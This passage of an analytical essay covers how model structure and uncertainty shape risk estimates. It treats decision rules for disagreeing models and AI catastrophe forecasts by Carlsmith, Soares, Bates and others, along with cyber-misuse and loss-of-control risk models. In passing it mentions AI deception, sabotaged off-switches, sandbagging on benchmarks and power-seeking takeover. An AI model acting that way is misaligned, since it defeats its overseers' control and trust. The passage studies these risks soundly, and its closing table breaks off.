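In this example, the narrowest set depends on which scores the analysts use. MPS19 also scored the models on their forecasts, and the two best performers give about 6.2 and 7 earthquakes a year. Zanetti describes the panel as highly confident in the pair 4.75 and 6.1, although in Hill's scheme such a precise claim should get less confidence than a broader one.

Experts also judge the final figure directly instead of the parts of each model. This lets them reject an implausible result from a model they otherwise trust. But they may also steer towards a figure they expected, which is why SSHAC teams see early hazard results only as ratios.

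### Rules that penalise disagreement

A decision-maker can also keep the weights and penalise options whose results vary between models. Borgonovo and colleagues recommend a rule of this kind, published in 2005 by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, for choices such as how to renovate a nuclear plant. In slightly simplified notation, the value of an option is

V = Σᵢ wᵢ v( Σⱼ pᵢ(Sⱼ) u(xⱼ) )

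The inner sum multiplies the probability of each scenario Sⱼ by the utility u of its consequence xⱼ, which gives the option's expected utility if model i is right. The outer sum applies a second function, v, to each model's expected utility and then averages the results with the weights wᵢ. If v is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. If v is concave (curves downwards), a loss under one model counts for more than an equally large gain under another.

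Suppose the plant needs its safeguards ten times a year and a double failure costs £100 million. The expected loss is £100,000 a year under model A and £1 million under model B. Separate maintenance crews would cost £250,000 a year and remove any shared cause, which makes the total £350,000 under either model. Let u be minus the cost in units of £100,000, and let v(y) = −y²:

| Option | Model A | Model B | Mean cost | V |
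|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one crew | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | −(0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 10²) = −20.8 |
| Separate crews | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −3.5² = −12.25 |

Keeping one crew has the lower mean cost, but separate crews have the higher V. Under the rule, a single crew is equivalent to a guaranteed cost of £456,000 (the square root of 20.8 is 4.56). Squaring is a strong penalty, but a milder one gives the same choice if the exponent is above about 1.4.

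The rule makes the degree of caution explicit, but somebody has to choose v, and no data can show which v is correct. It also shares a weakness with percentiles, because its ranking depends on whether the carelessness is permanent or varies between occasions. If the careless crew worked on a random fifth of occasions, the single crew would have a known expected cost of 2.8 and a V of −7.84, and the rule would choose it. The chance of harm on one occasion is the same in both cases, so anyone persuaded by the coin argument will reject the extra penalty. Others may accept it because a permanent shared cause would affect the plant year after year.

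### Support and plausibility

A single probability can also hide how little evidence there is behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, raises this problem with "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn explains the alternative with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. Three questions about the next roll have different answers:

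- **Belief**, the support for a star, is 1/6, because only one face certainly has one.
- **Plausibility**, what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star, is 4/6, because only two faces certainly lack one.
- **Probability** is 1/3, if the unseen faces have stars as often as the seen ones.

These are the lower and upper weights of Dempster-Shafer theory. Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. Belief, the lower weight, is C. Plausibility, the upper weight, is 1 − N. Probability is C/(C + N).

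In one study that Lohn cites, a group concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. The two groups could nevertheless have the same belief:

| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

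In this case the groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they do not know. Nobody asked them about this, so the numbers describe only a possible disagreement. Lohn therefore proposes that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence for the event is and how strong the evidence against it is.

The questions take little effort to ask and could reveal what a disagreement is about. The arithmetic is less reliable. The concerned group's 0.25 is the ratio of two tiny numbers, and if its ignorance were split evenly between the two outcomes, the probability would be about 0.5. Combining experts' beliefs is harder still. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remainder for each is ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32. If the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined belief is 0.042 by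 one standard rule and 0.03 by another. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. High plausibility is also a poor guide to priorities, because almost any danger that nobody has studied is highly plausible in this sense.

### When the rule does not matter

Sometimes every model ranks two options the same way. The decision-maker can then drop the worse one without weights, percentiles or a penalty for disagreement. Suppose the plant could also buy better parts for £50,000 a year, which would halve both safeguards' failure rates but leave any shared cause responsible for 10% of failures. The yearly totals, in thousands of pounds, are:

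| Option | Model A | Model B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 | 1,000 | 280 |
| Separate crews | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Better parts | 75 | 550 | 170 |
| Better parts and separate crews | 325 | 325 | 325 |

Under both models, better parts are preferable to changing nothing, and separate crews with better parts are preferable to separate crews alone. That leaves two of the four options, better parts alone or both measures together, and only the choice between these depends on the decision rule. Better parts alone is the better choice under the mean or the squared penalty, while a decision-maker who wants the least bad worst case should choose both measures.

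An option that ranks first under every model may still not be the best choice if the list of models or options is incomplete. For example, a fire that bypasses both safeguards would add the same loss to every row of the table and leave the ranking unchanged, but the best option might then be a fire barrier that is not in the table.

### What a test is worth

When the models disagree about the best option, the decision-maker can test which is right, but a test is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. The National Academies panel recommends comparing how much each uncertainty affects the final result with the effort needed to reduce it, and considers a limited sensitivity analysis sufficient for this.

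In the original choice between one crew and separate crews, a decision-maker who minimises the mean cost over one year would choose one crew without a test, at a mean cost of £280,000. With a perfect test, they would choose one crew if model A is right and separate crews if model B is right, at a mean cost of 0.8 × £100,000 + 0.2 × £350,000 = £150,000. The test is therefore worth up to £130,000 to them. Someone who uses the squared penalty would pay up to £185,000 for it.

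Real tests are imperfect. If engineers could check the second safeguard on 20 occasions when the first is broken, it would pass every time with probability 0.82 under model A and 0.12 under model B. The best plan is to hire separate crews if any check fails and otherwise keep one crew. This brings the average cost down to about £202,000, which makes the checks worth about £78,000. Waiting a year to see whether both safeguards fail in ordinary use is worth only about £1,100, because a double failure is so unlikely under either model that the wait would almost never change the decision.

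The value of a test also depends on the other options. Once better parts are available, the mean cost without a test falls to £170,000, and a perfect test would reduce it only to £125,000. The test's value drops from £130,000 to £45,000 because better parts reduce the loss whichever model is right.

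## How the arrangement of steps drives estimates of AI catastrophe

In the two safeguards example, harm occurs only if both safeguards fail, so the risk is 0.0001 if the failures are independent. If either failure were enough to cause harm, the same failure rates would give a risk of about 0.02, roughly 200 times as high. Forecasters usually estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by breaking it into steps, giving each step a probability and combining them. Their answer also depends heavily on structure, in this case whether they think everything must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen or everything must go right to prevent one. Several of the best-known estimates date from 2021 to 2023. AI has changed too much since then for them to be useful as forecasts, but they show how structure affects the result.

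### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the argument that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. The argument has six steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

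| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
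| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps. Modest increases can double the result. Raising the first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%.

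The estimate covers only one way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith mentions others, and the risk from those would add to the estimate.

The main structural assumption is that every step is necessary. One critic doubted this for the second and third steps, because some people would build such systems out of curiosity, and some would deploy a dangerous design even if a safe one were easy to build. If the later steps were just as probable without those two, the remaining four steps would give a risk of 16%. Raising the probability of the first step from 65% to 100% increases the estimate only to 7.9%.

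### Catastrophe as the default

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, made a broader objection in 2022. He thought that catastrophe was the default, with a probability above 90% within our lifetimes, and that avoiding it required many things to go right. Some readers had assumed he thought catastrophe required an unlikely series of events.

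These conditions fall into three groups. The state of the world must allow a leading organization enough time to build a safe system and use it well. Researchers must solve alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system's goals compatible with what people want, and foresee every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. The organization must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, notice warning signs and keep its technology from leaking.

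Soares did not give these requirements separate probabilities, but a simple calculation shows what the reversal does. Suppose each step has a 50% chance of going badly, independently of the others:

| Number of steps | Risk if catastrophe needs every step to go badly | Risk if survival needs every step to go well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

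With four steps, the second arrangement gives 15 times the risk of the first, although every input is the same. In a fault tree, the first would be an AND gate and the second an OR gate. For example, the failure of a two-pump cooling system is an AND gate if the system can run on one pump, and an OR gate if it needs both. Adding steps lowers the first estimate and raises the second, so a forecaster can push the answer towards 0% or 100% just by describing the argument in more detail.

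The problem may combine both arrangements. Suppose survival requires two things, and each can be achieved in two ways that each have a 50% chance of success. If all these chances are independent, each requirement has a 75% chance of being met, and the risk is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. Soares allows for substitutes of this kind. For example, a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organization.

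Soares also accepts that the requirements are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competently people respond. A more competent world would be more likely to meet each requirement, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Correlation brings the estimates from the two arrangements closer together. If all four steps always went the same way, both estimates would be 50%. If there were an even chance that the steps all went the same way or were independent, the estimates would be 28% and 72%.

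Soares's list has gaps too. One reader pointed out that it assumes an early AI system with the wrong goals would defeat humanity. If that is uncertain, humanity could survive even if something on the list goes wrong.

### Uncertain inputs in a fixed structure

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) left the structure of Carlsmith's model almost unchanged and propagated the uncertainty in its inputs. Alex Bates, a health economist who also writes as Froolow, entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. A search of online forums had found 11 suitable models, but they all used the same steps, since they were Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put different numbers into it.

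Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities or better, would be invented. They also separated a loss of control from deliberate misuse:

| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
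| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |

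When Bates asked directly for the overall risk, the averages were somewhat higher, at 23.2% for all respondents and 39.1% for the experts. Most of the gap between experts and others came from the fifth step, whether people could contain a dangerous system.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each run randomly picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers together. This method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilizations. About half the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds (the average of their logarithms, converted back to a probability). The ordinary mean was 9.65%.

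### Why the mean and the median separate

Bates was right that the results would be lopsided. When probabilities are multiplied, one low value makes the result low, because no other value can exceed 100% to offset it. Most combinations therefore give a result below the mean, and a few in which every value is high give one far above it.

Take four independent steps again, but suppose that each probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, so its mean is still 50%. In the middle column, these are the chances that a step goes badly. In the last column, they are the chances that it goes well:

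| Steps at 90% | Chance of this combination | Risk if catastrophe needs every step to go badly | Risk if survival needs every step to go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.09% | 99.91% |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.81% | 99.19% |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 7.29% | 92.71% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 65.61% | 34.39% |
| Median | – | 0.81% | 99.19% |
| Mean | – | 6.25% | 93.75% |

In the first arrangement, the product of the step probabilities is the chance of catastrophe, and its median is well below its mean. In the reversed arrangement, the product is the chance of survival, so its low median means a high median risk. The same uncertainty about the inputs therefore lowers the median risk in the first arrangement and raises it in the second.

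Neither mean differs from the result with every input fixed at 50%. If the inputs p₁ to pₙ are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means:

E[p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] × … × E[pₙ]

Correlation between the inputs changes the mean. If all four inputs were equally likely to be 10% together or 90% together, the mean risk would be 33% in the first arrangement and 67% in the second.

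A reader of Bates's essay used the formula for independent inputs to predict the simulation's mean without running it. Multiplying the ordinary mean answers to the six questions gave 9.74%, close to the simulated 9.65%. The small difference came from missing answers and random sampling. The 18.7% comes from taking the geometric mean of odds for each question and then multiplying the results, while the 1.6% comes from multiplying first and then taking the geometric mean of odds. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore doesn't show that allowing for uncertainty lowers the probability of catastrophe.

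### Objections to the 1.6%

Several readers argued that the ordinary mean is the right summary if the runs represent worlds we might live in. Suppose someone needs two coins to land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with equal probability. The chance of success is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, the fair basis for a bet. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%. Another reader noted that 7.6% of Bates's runs had a risk above 35%. Those runs alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%.

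Bates replied that no single average is best for every purpose and that the essay was mainly about the distribution. Geometric means of odds have a good record for combining several people's forecasts of the same event. That record supports using them to combine the respondents' answers, but it doesn't justify using them to average over possible worlds.

A second objection was that the simulation mixed different people's answers. Suppose one person gives all six steps a 10% chance and another gives them all 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives overall estimates of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking each answer at random from the two people lowers the average to 2.6%, because most runs mix their answers in a way that neither would accept. The effect was smaller in the real survey but still mattered. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the ordinary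 mean was 17.3%, nearly twice the simulated figure, and the geometric mean of the odds was 2.3%.

Unusually low answers also had a large effect. After Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

The distribution is also hard to interpret. One reader imagined two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. The first thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss. The second thinks alignment is either easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance, but doesn't know which. Only the second believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds, yet the survey would record the same number for both. The spread of Bates's results therefore measures how much respondents disagree, which may be very different from how much the risk depends on unknown facts. Bates acknowledged relying on the survey as a guide to reality,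 and used the results to recommend separate strategies for low-risk and high-risk worlds. That recommendation needs stronger evidence that the spread represents such worlds.

The most important objection was about structure. A critic predicted that the same survey and sampling method would give far higher risks if the questions followed an argument like Soares's. Bates agreed that structure needed its own essay. Bates had partially checked its effect by merging some of the six steps to leave four, which hardly changed the geometric mean, but the merged version still assumed that catastrophe requires everything to go wrong.

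### A race between alignment and catastrophe

Bates's second essay, written for a later contest, tested a different structural assumption. Carlsmith's argument doesn't specify when its steps happen, but a solution to alignment can prevent a catastrophe only if it comes first. Bates therefore restructured the argument around which of three outcomes happens first: an out-of-control AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or permanent totalitarian rule.

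In the model, each step towards an outcome had a probability and a duration. To isolate the effect of timing, Bates fixed the probabilities at their average values and drew only the dates from the survey. In each of thousands of runs, whichever outcome came first prevented the others. This race between outcomes lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%, a drop of nearly a third.

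Alignment could be solved before a catastrophe even though its median date is later, because the possible dates overlap. Respondents' median date for solving alignment was 2060, while their median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked. If both dates were fixed at their medians, alignment would always come too late. But if the dates are centered on 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, with independent normal errors that each have a standard deviation of 15 years, alignment comes first about 41% of the time. Bates also found that moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

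The new structure has its own problems, several of which Bates listed. It treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all risk, and assumes that progress depends on time rather than money or expertise. Some of the reduction also comes from other disasters happening first, which does not improve safety. Respondents may also have already allowed for a timely solution to alignment when they estimated the probability of each step. If so, the race counts that possibility twice, and the true reduction is smaller than a third.

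Even so, the second essay is better evidence than the first about how structure affects the estimate. It changes one assumption, keeps the step probabilities fixed, and gets a different mean. In the first essay, the simulation gave the same mean as multiplying the step probabilities.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2025, list ways in which humanity could survive. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes this as a reversal of the usual approach, because it starts from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what could prevent that. There are four survival stories:

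- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Although this approach starts from catastrophe, as Soares does, it has the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's. One success is enough for survival, so the risk is the probability that all four fail. Each chance of success assumes that the earlier layers have failed:

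| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of success, and the resulting risks differ by a factor of 6,561. For someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success, the paper reports a risk between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 24% is the risk with five layers instead of four.

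Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think this arrangement puts the burden on people who dismiss the risk to explain how humanity will survive. They argue that the risk is at least 5%. If someone gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance, for example, they must give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%. This calculation is a useful check on whether someone's estimates are consistent, but it doesn't show that 80% or 75% is too optimistic.

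These risks are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because the paper considers a period of a few thousand years and counts near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction.

Leonard Dung objected that there may be other ways to survive, so the method gives only an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. For example, in a world with many powerful AI systems, the aligned ones might restrain the others. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story and agree that their figure is an upper bound in principle, though they doubt that it is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away. This comparison makes the method seem more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why friends miss parties, but nobody has seen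 a civilization survive extremely powerful AI.

In Soares's arrangement, a catch-all raises the estimated risk. Four unknown requirements for survival, each with a 50% chance of being met, would raise the risk on Soares's side of the earlier comparison from 93.75% to 99.6%, whereas the unknown barriers in Grossi's example could only lower the risk from 6.25%.

### Dependence between the layers

Grossi also argues that 6.25% is too low even for someone with no information about the four layers. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI that is already aligned, and this method is unavailable if alignment has failed. Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not, and considers them equally likely. The chance that oversight works after alignment has failed then drops from 50% to 25%, and the risk becomes

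0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

The risk rises from 6.25% to 9.375%, an increase of 50%, not the roughly 33% that Grossi gives. A third kind of oversight, banning powerful AI, is unavailable if the cultural plateau has failed. Only one of the three equally likely kinds is then still available, so oversight has a one-in-six chance of success, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

The drop to 25% also assumes that oversight without aligned AI is equally likely to work whether or not alignment succeeds. Leaving aside the plateaus, say alignment has a 50% chance of success and each of the two kinds of oversight has a 25% chance overall. Under that assumption, oversight without aligned AI still has a 25% chance of working after alignment fails. But the paper defines oversight as happening only when alignment has failed. If the whole 25% falls in that half of the cases, the chance of success there is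 50%, and the risk stays at 6.25%. Grossi's figures therefore illustrate how dependence could affect the risk, but they do not follow from ignorance about the layers.

The broader point that the layers depend on one another is sound, and it affects which remedies make sense. Grossi describes a case in which a failed attempt to ban powerful AI drains money from research, so people understand the systems less well when they arrive anyway. Trying to secure one layer would then have weakened oversight. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in the other direction, in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody sees a disaster, so no ban follows, and a more powerful system destroys humanity ten years later. A forecaster who raised the chance of success for one layer and left the others unchanged would misjudge the effect of these measures.

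### Giving weight to both arrangements

One critic of Bates's first essay suggested what amounts to the alternative-hypotheses approach, with weights based on a survey of how good people think each model is. The approach suits the problem because the two arrangements are rival models of the same risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 0.8 to the view that catastrophe needs four things to go badly and 0.2 to the view that survival needs four things to go well, with every step at 50%. The combined risk is

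0.8 × 6.25% + 0.2 × 93.75% = 23.75%

The second view has a fifth of the weight but contributes 79% of the estimate. Halving its weight to 0.1 lowers the estimate to 15%, while raising the probability of every step in the first view from 50% to 55% adds only 2.3 percentage points. In this example, a forecaster would learn more from evidence about which steps are necessary and which can substitute for one another than from a slightly better estimate of each step's probability.

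## Representing competing threat models in quantitative AI risk assessment

Since 2025, researchers have built AI risk models that are more detailed than the arguments of individual forecasters. Most of these models cover cyberattacks by people using AI. Each starts from a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm with or through an AI system, and by what steps. The researchers handle uncertain numbers carefully, but most of their models represent each threat with only one structure.

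The earlier Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) started from disagreements about structure. Its 2022 summary report built on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The team linked the main hypotheses in debates about catastrophic AI risk into a network, so that someone who rejects one hypothesis can trace which conclusions depend on it. The software version of the network can take probabilities, but the project mapped the debate rather than estimating the risk.

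### Scenario models of cyberattacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
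4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Propagate the experts' uncertainty through the model by Monte Carlo simulation.

If 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year. In the sixth step, every run draws new values for such inputs but uses the same diagram of attack steps. Such diagrams often include a "leak" term, the probability that an attack succeeds by a route missing from the diagram. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, although they do not claim to have included every route. Suppose an attacker can get into a network by two independent routes, with chances of 20% and 10%. The chance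 of getting in is 28% without a leak term and 31.6% with a leak of 5%.

They also tested whether a reviewer would notice errors by sending a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is good evidence that reviewers can spot wrong numbers, but not that they would spot a missing step. In the experiments with incomplete fault trees, even experienced mechanics allowed too little for missing branches.

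Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics. In each model, a tactic either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if all its tactics do. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss. The team presents the figures as illustrations rather than forecasts.

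The inputs alone were a large source of uncertainty. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, while language models acting as experts covered all nine scenarios. For the ransomware scenario, the human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the language models' estimates.

The nine models describe different pathways to harm rather than competing accounts of the same one. Amateurs can send phishing emails in the same year that a state steals secrets, so the losses from each pathway are added together. Modelling more scenarios covers more of the total risk, but it does not test the structure of any one model.

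### Networks, hazard searches and a bow-tie

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow links a quantity to one that depends on it. For example, the chance that a phishing email works might depend on how convincing it is and whether the target's filter is up to date. The analyst gives each node a table of probabilities, covering every combination of values of the nodes that feed into it. When evidence about one node arrives, the analyst uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the others. The tables grow quickly as inputs are added, and a node with ten yes-or-no inputs needs 1,024 rows.

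Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend such networks for judging when an AI system makes cyberattacks intolerably risky. They separate choosing the nodes and arrows from filling in the probabilities. They also call for regular reviews of the structure, because new evidence changes the probabilities automatically but the arrows stay the same until someone redraws them. They leave open whether to build one large network or several, perhaps one for each class of threshold. Networks divided by threshold class would again cover different questions rather than offer rival answers to the same one.

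They also suggest ways to check a network without a record of catastrophes. Analysts can ask whether it matches known attack sequences, whether it omits an important variable, and whether it would have predicted recent incidents. One possible test case is an espionage campaign that the AI developer Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. These checks can reveal a bad structure, but two different structures could pass them all.

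Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors put more effort into finding hazards. In their 2025 method, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact. They trace pathways forward from the system to possible harms and backward from the harms to the system, then produce broad bands of risk with the assumptions written down. This method guards against missing pathways better than starting from familiar attacks does. But Murray and colleagues report that its suggested formula for likelihood has a fixed form, which multiplies the chance that a capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that harm follows.

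A model of loss of control over AI, published in June 2026, shows how narrow a range of estimates can be when the structure is fixed. It is a bow-tie model, in which a fault tree of causes leads to the unwanted event and an event tree of consequences follows from it. Each of the six threats, such as deceptive AI or sabotaged off-switches, has two or three barriers against it. The model multiplies each threat's probability by the chances that its barriers fail, then adds up the six results. In 1,000 runs, the median probability of losing control by 2070 was 12.8%, with a 90% range from 11.3% to 14.4%.

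The calculation draws each of the 23 inputs on the left side separately, so high and low values largely cancel. When the model's builders moved only the six threat probabilities up or down together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. The calculation also assumes that the barriers fail independently, and this structural assumption matters even more. With every input at its central value, the model gives about 12%. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the same inputs would give about 38%.

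### Five steps and one hidden capability

A smaller example isolates the effect of such dependence. An attack needs five steps, and records show that attackers who use AI succeed at each step half the time. Two structures fit those records:

- **Separate skills:** success at one step has no bearing on the others. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.
- **One capability:** a single ability decides all five steps. Half the attackers have an AI system with this ability and the other half do not, so the attack succeeds 50% of the time.

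If the separate-skills structure has a weight of 0.7 and the one-capability structure a weight of 0.3, the combined probability is 0.7 × 3.1% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 17%. The one-capability structure contributes 87% of that figure. Widening the inputs of the separate-skills structure would not reveal the one-capability structure. Even if each of the five steps had a 60% chance of success, separate skills would give only 7.8%.

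The structure also affects how much an improvement in AI raises the risk. Raising the probability of every step from 50% to 60% multiplies the risk by 2.5 if the skills are separate, but only by 1.2 if one capability determines the outcome of every step. An analyst who reports only the relative increase due to AI therefore needs to know which structure is right.

Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous one and the AI's benchmark score, which can in principle represent any dependence between steps. An expert who gives the one-capability structure a weight of 0.3 and the other 0.7 should answer 50% for the first step, then 65%, 73%, 82% and 89%. The chances rise because each success makes the one-capability structure more credible, and they multiply to 17%, the correct probability that all five steps succeed.

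These answers are hard to work out without writing down both structures first. The shortcut of mentioning only the previous step is exact if attackers reach a step only after completing all the earlier ones and the experts keep that in mind. An expert who considers only the previous step would answer 65% four times, for a total of 8.9%, about half the correct figure.

Following the same people through all five steps would distinguish the two structures. Out of 20 attackers, about ten would finish if one capability decides every step, and probably none or one if each step requires a separate skill. Testing the steps one at a time cannot distinguish the structures, because both predict 50% success at every step.

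### A procedure for rival threat models

Earthquake, nuclear and climate specialists have already dealt with most of these problems. The following procedure adapts their practices to AI:

1. **Separate pathways from rivals.** If two accounts could both be fully true, they are pathways.
2. **Write each rival as a complete model.** Give it its own steps, inputs and remedies. A multiplier on a favoured model would hide the reason for the difference.
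3. **Run the rivals separately,** each with its own input uncertainty.
4. **Show the results side by side.** An average can pass a safety limit that one credible model fails.
5. **Combine results only with stated weights.** Average the rivals within each pathway before combining the pathways.
6. **Allow for shared inputs.** If several models use the same uncertain quantity, draw it once per run and use that value in all of them.
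7. **Keep a reserve for unlisted pathways,** and explain how large it is and why.
8. **Name an observation that would tell the rivals apart.** If nobody can think of one, the weights will remain a matter of judgement.

The sixth step matters a great deal for AI because different risk models often rely on the same tests. All nine cyber models use the Cybench benchmark, the BountyBench benchmark, or both. A benchmark could understate what AI can do if the testers did not try hard enough or if the AI system deliberately did badly (sandbagging). Every estimate based on that benchmark would then likely be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if analysts explicitly modelled the probability of such an understatement, it would outweigh every other input.

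### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

People who worry about losing control of AI have at least two outcomes in mind. In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize control against people's wishes. In gradual disempowerment, governments, companies and individuals hand over one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Carlsmith's argument is about power-seeking systems, so it leaves out part of the gradual risk.

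Both accounts can be true, although they are often presented as competing views. A society could face both dangers in the same decade, and handing more decisions to AI could make a takeover easier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the two as separate risks and maps a pathway for each.

The rivals are inside each pathway. A takeover might require several skills that AI systems acquire separately, or one general ability might bring them all at once. Gradual disempowerment might correct itself, because organizations take tasks back when the results are bad. Or it might reinforce itself, because people lose the skills they would need to take the tasks back. Suppose the takeover models give risks of 2% and 20%, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the gradual models give 4% and 30%, with equal weights. These numbers are invented, and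 the last column assumes that the two pathways are independent once the models are fixed:

| Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Weight | Risk of losing control either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills (2%) | Self-correcting (4%) | 0.4 | 5.9% |
| One general ability (20%) | Self-correcting (4%) | 0.1 | 23.2% |
| Separate skills (2%) | Self-reinforcing (30%) | 0.4 | 31.4% |
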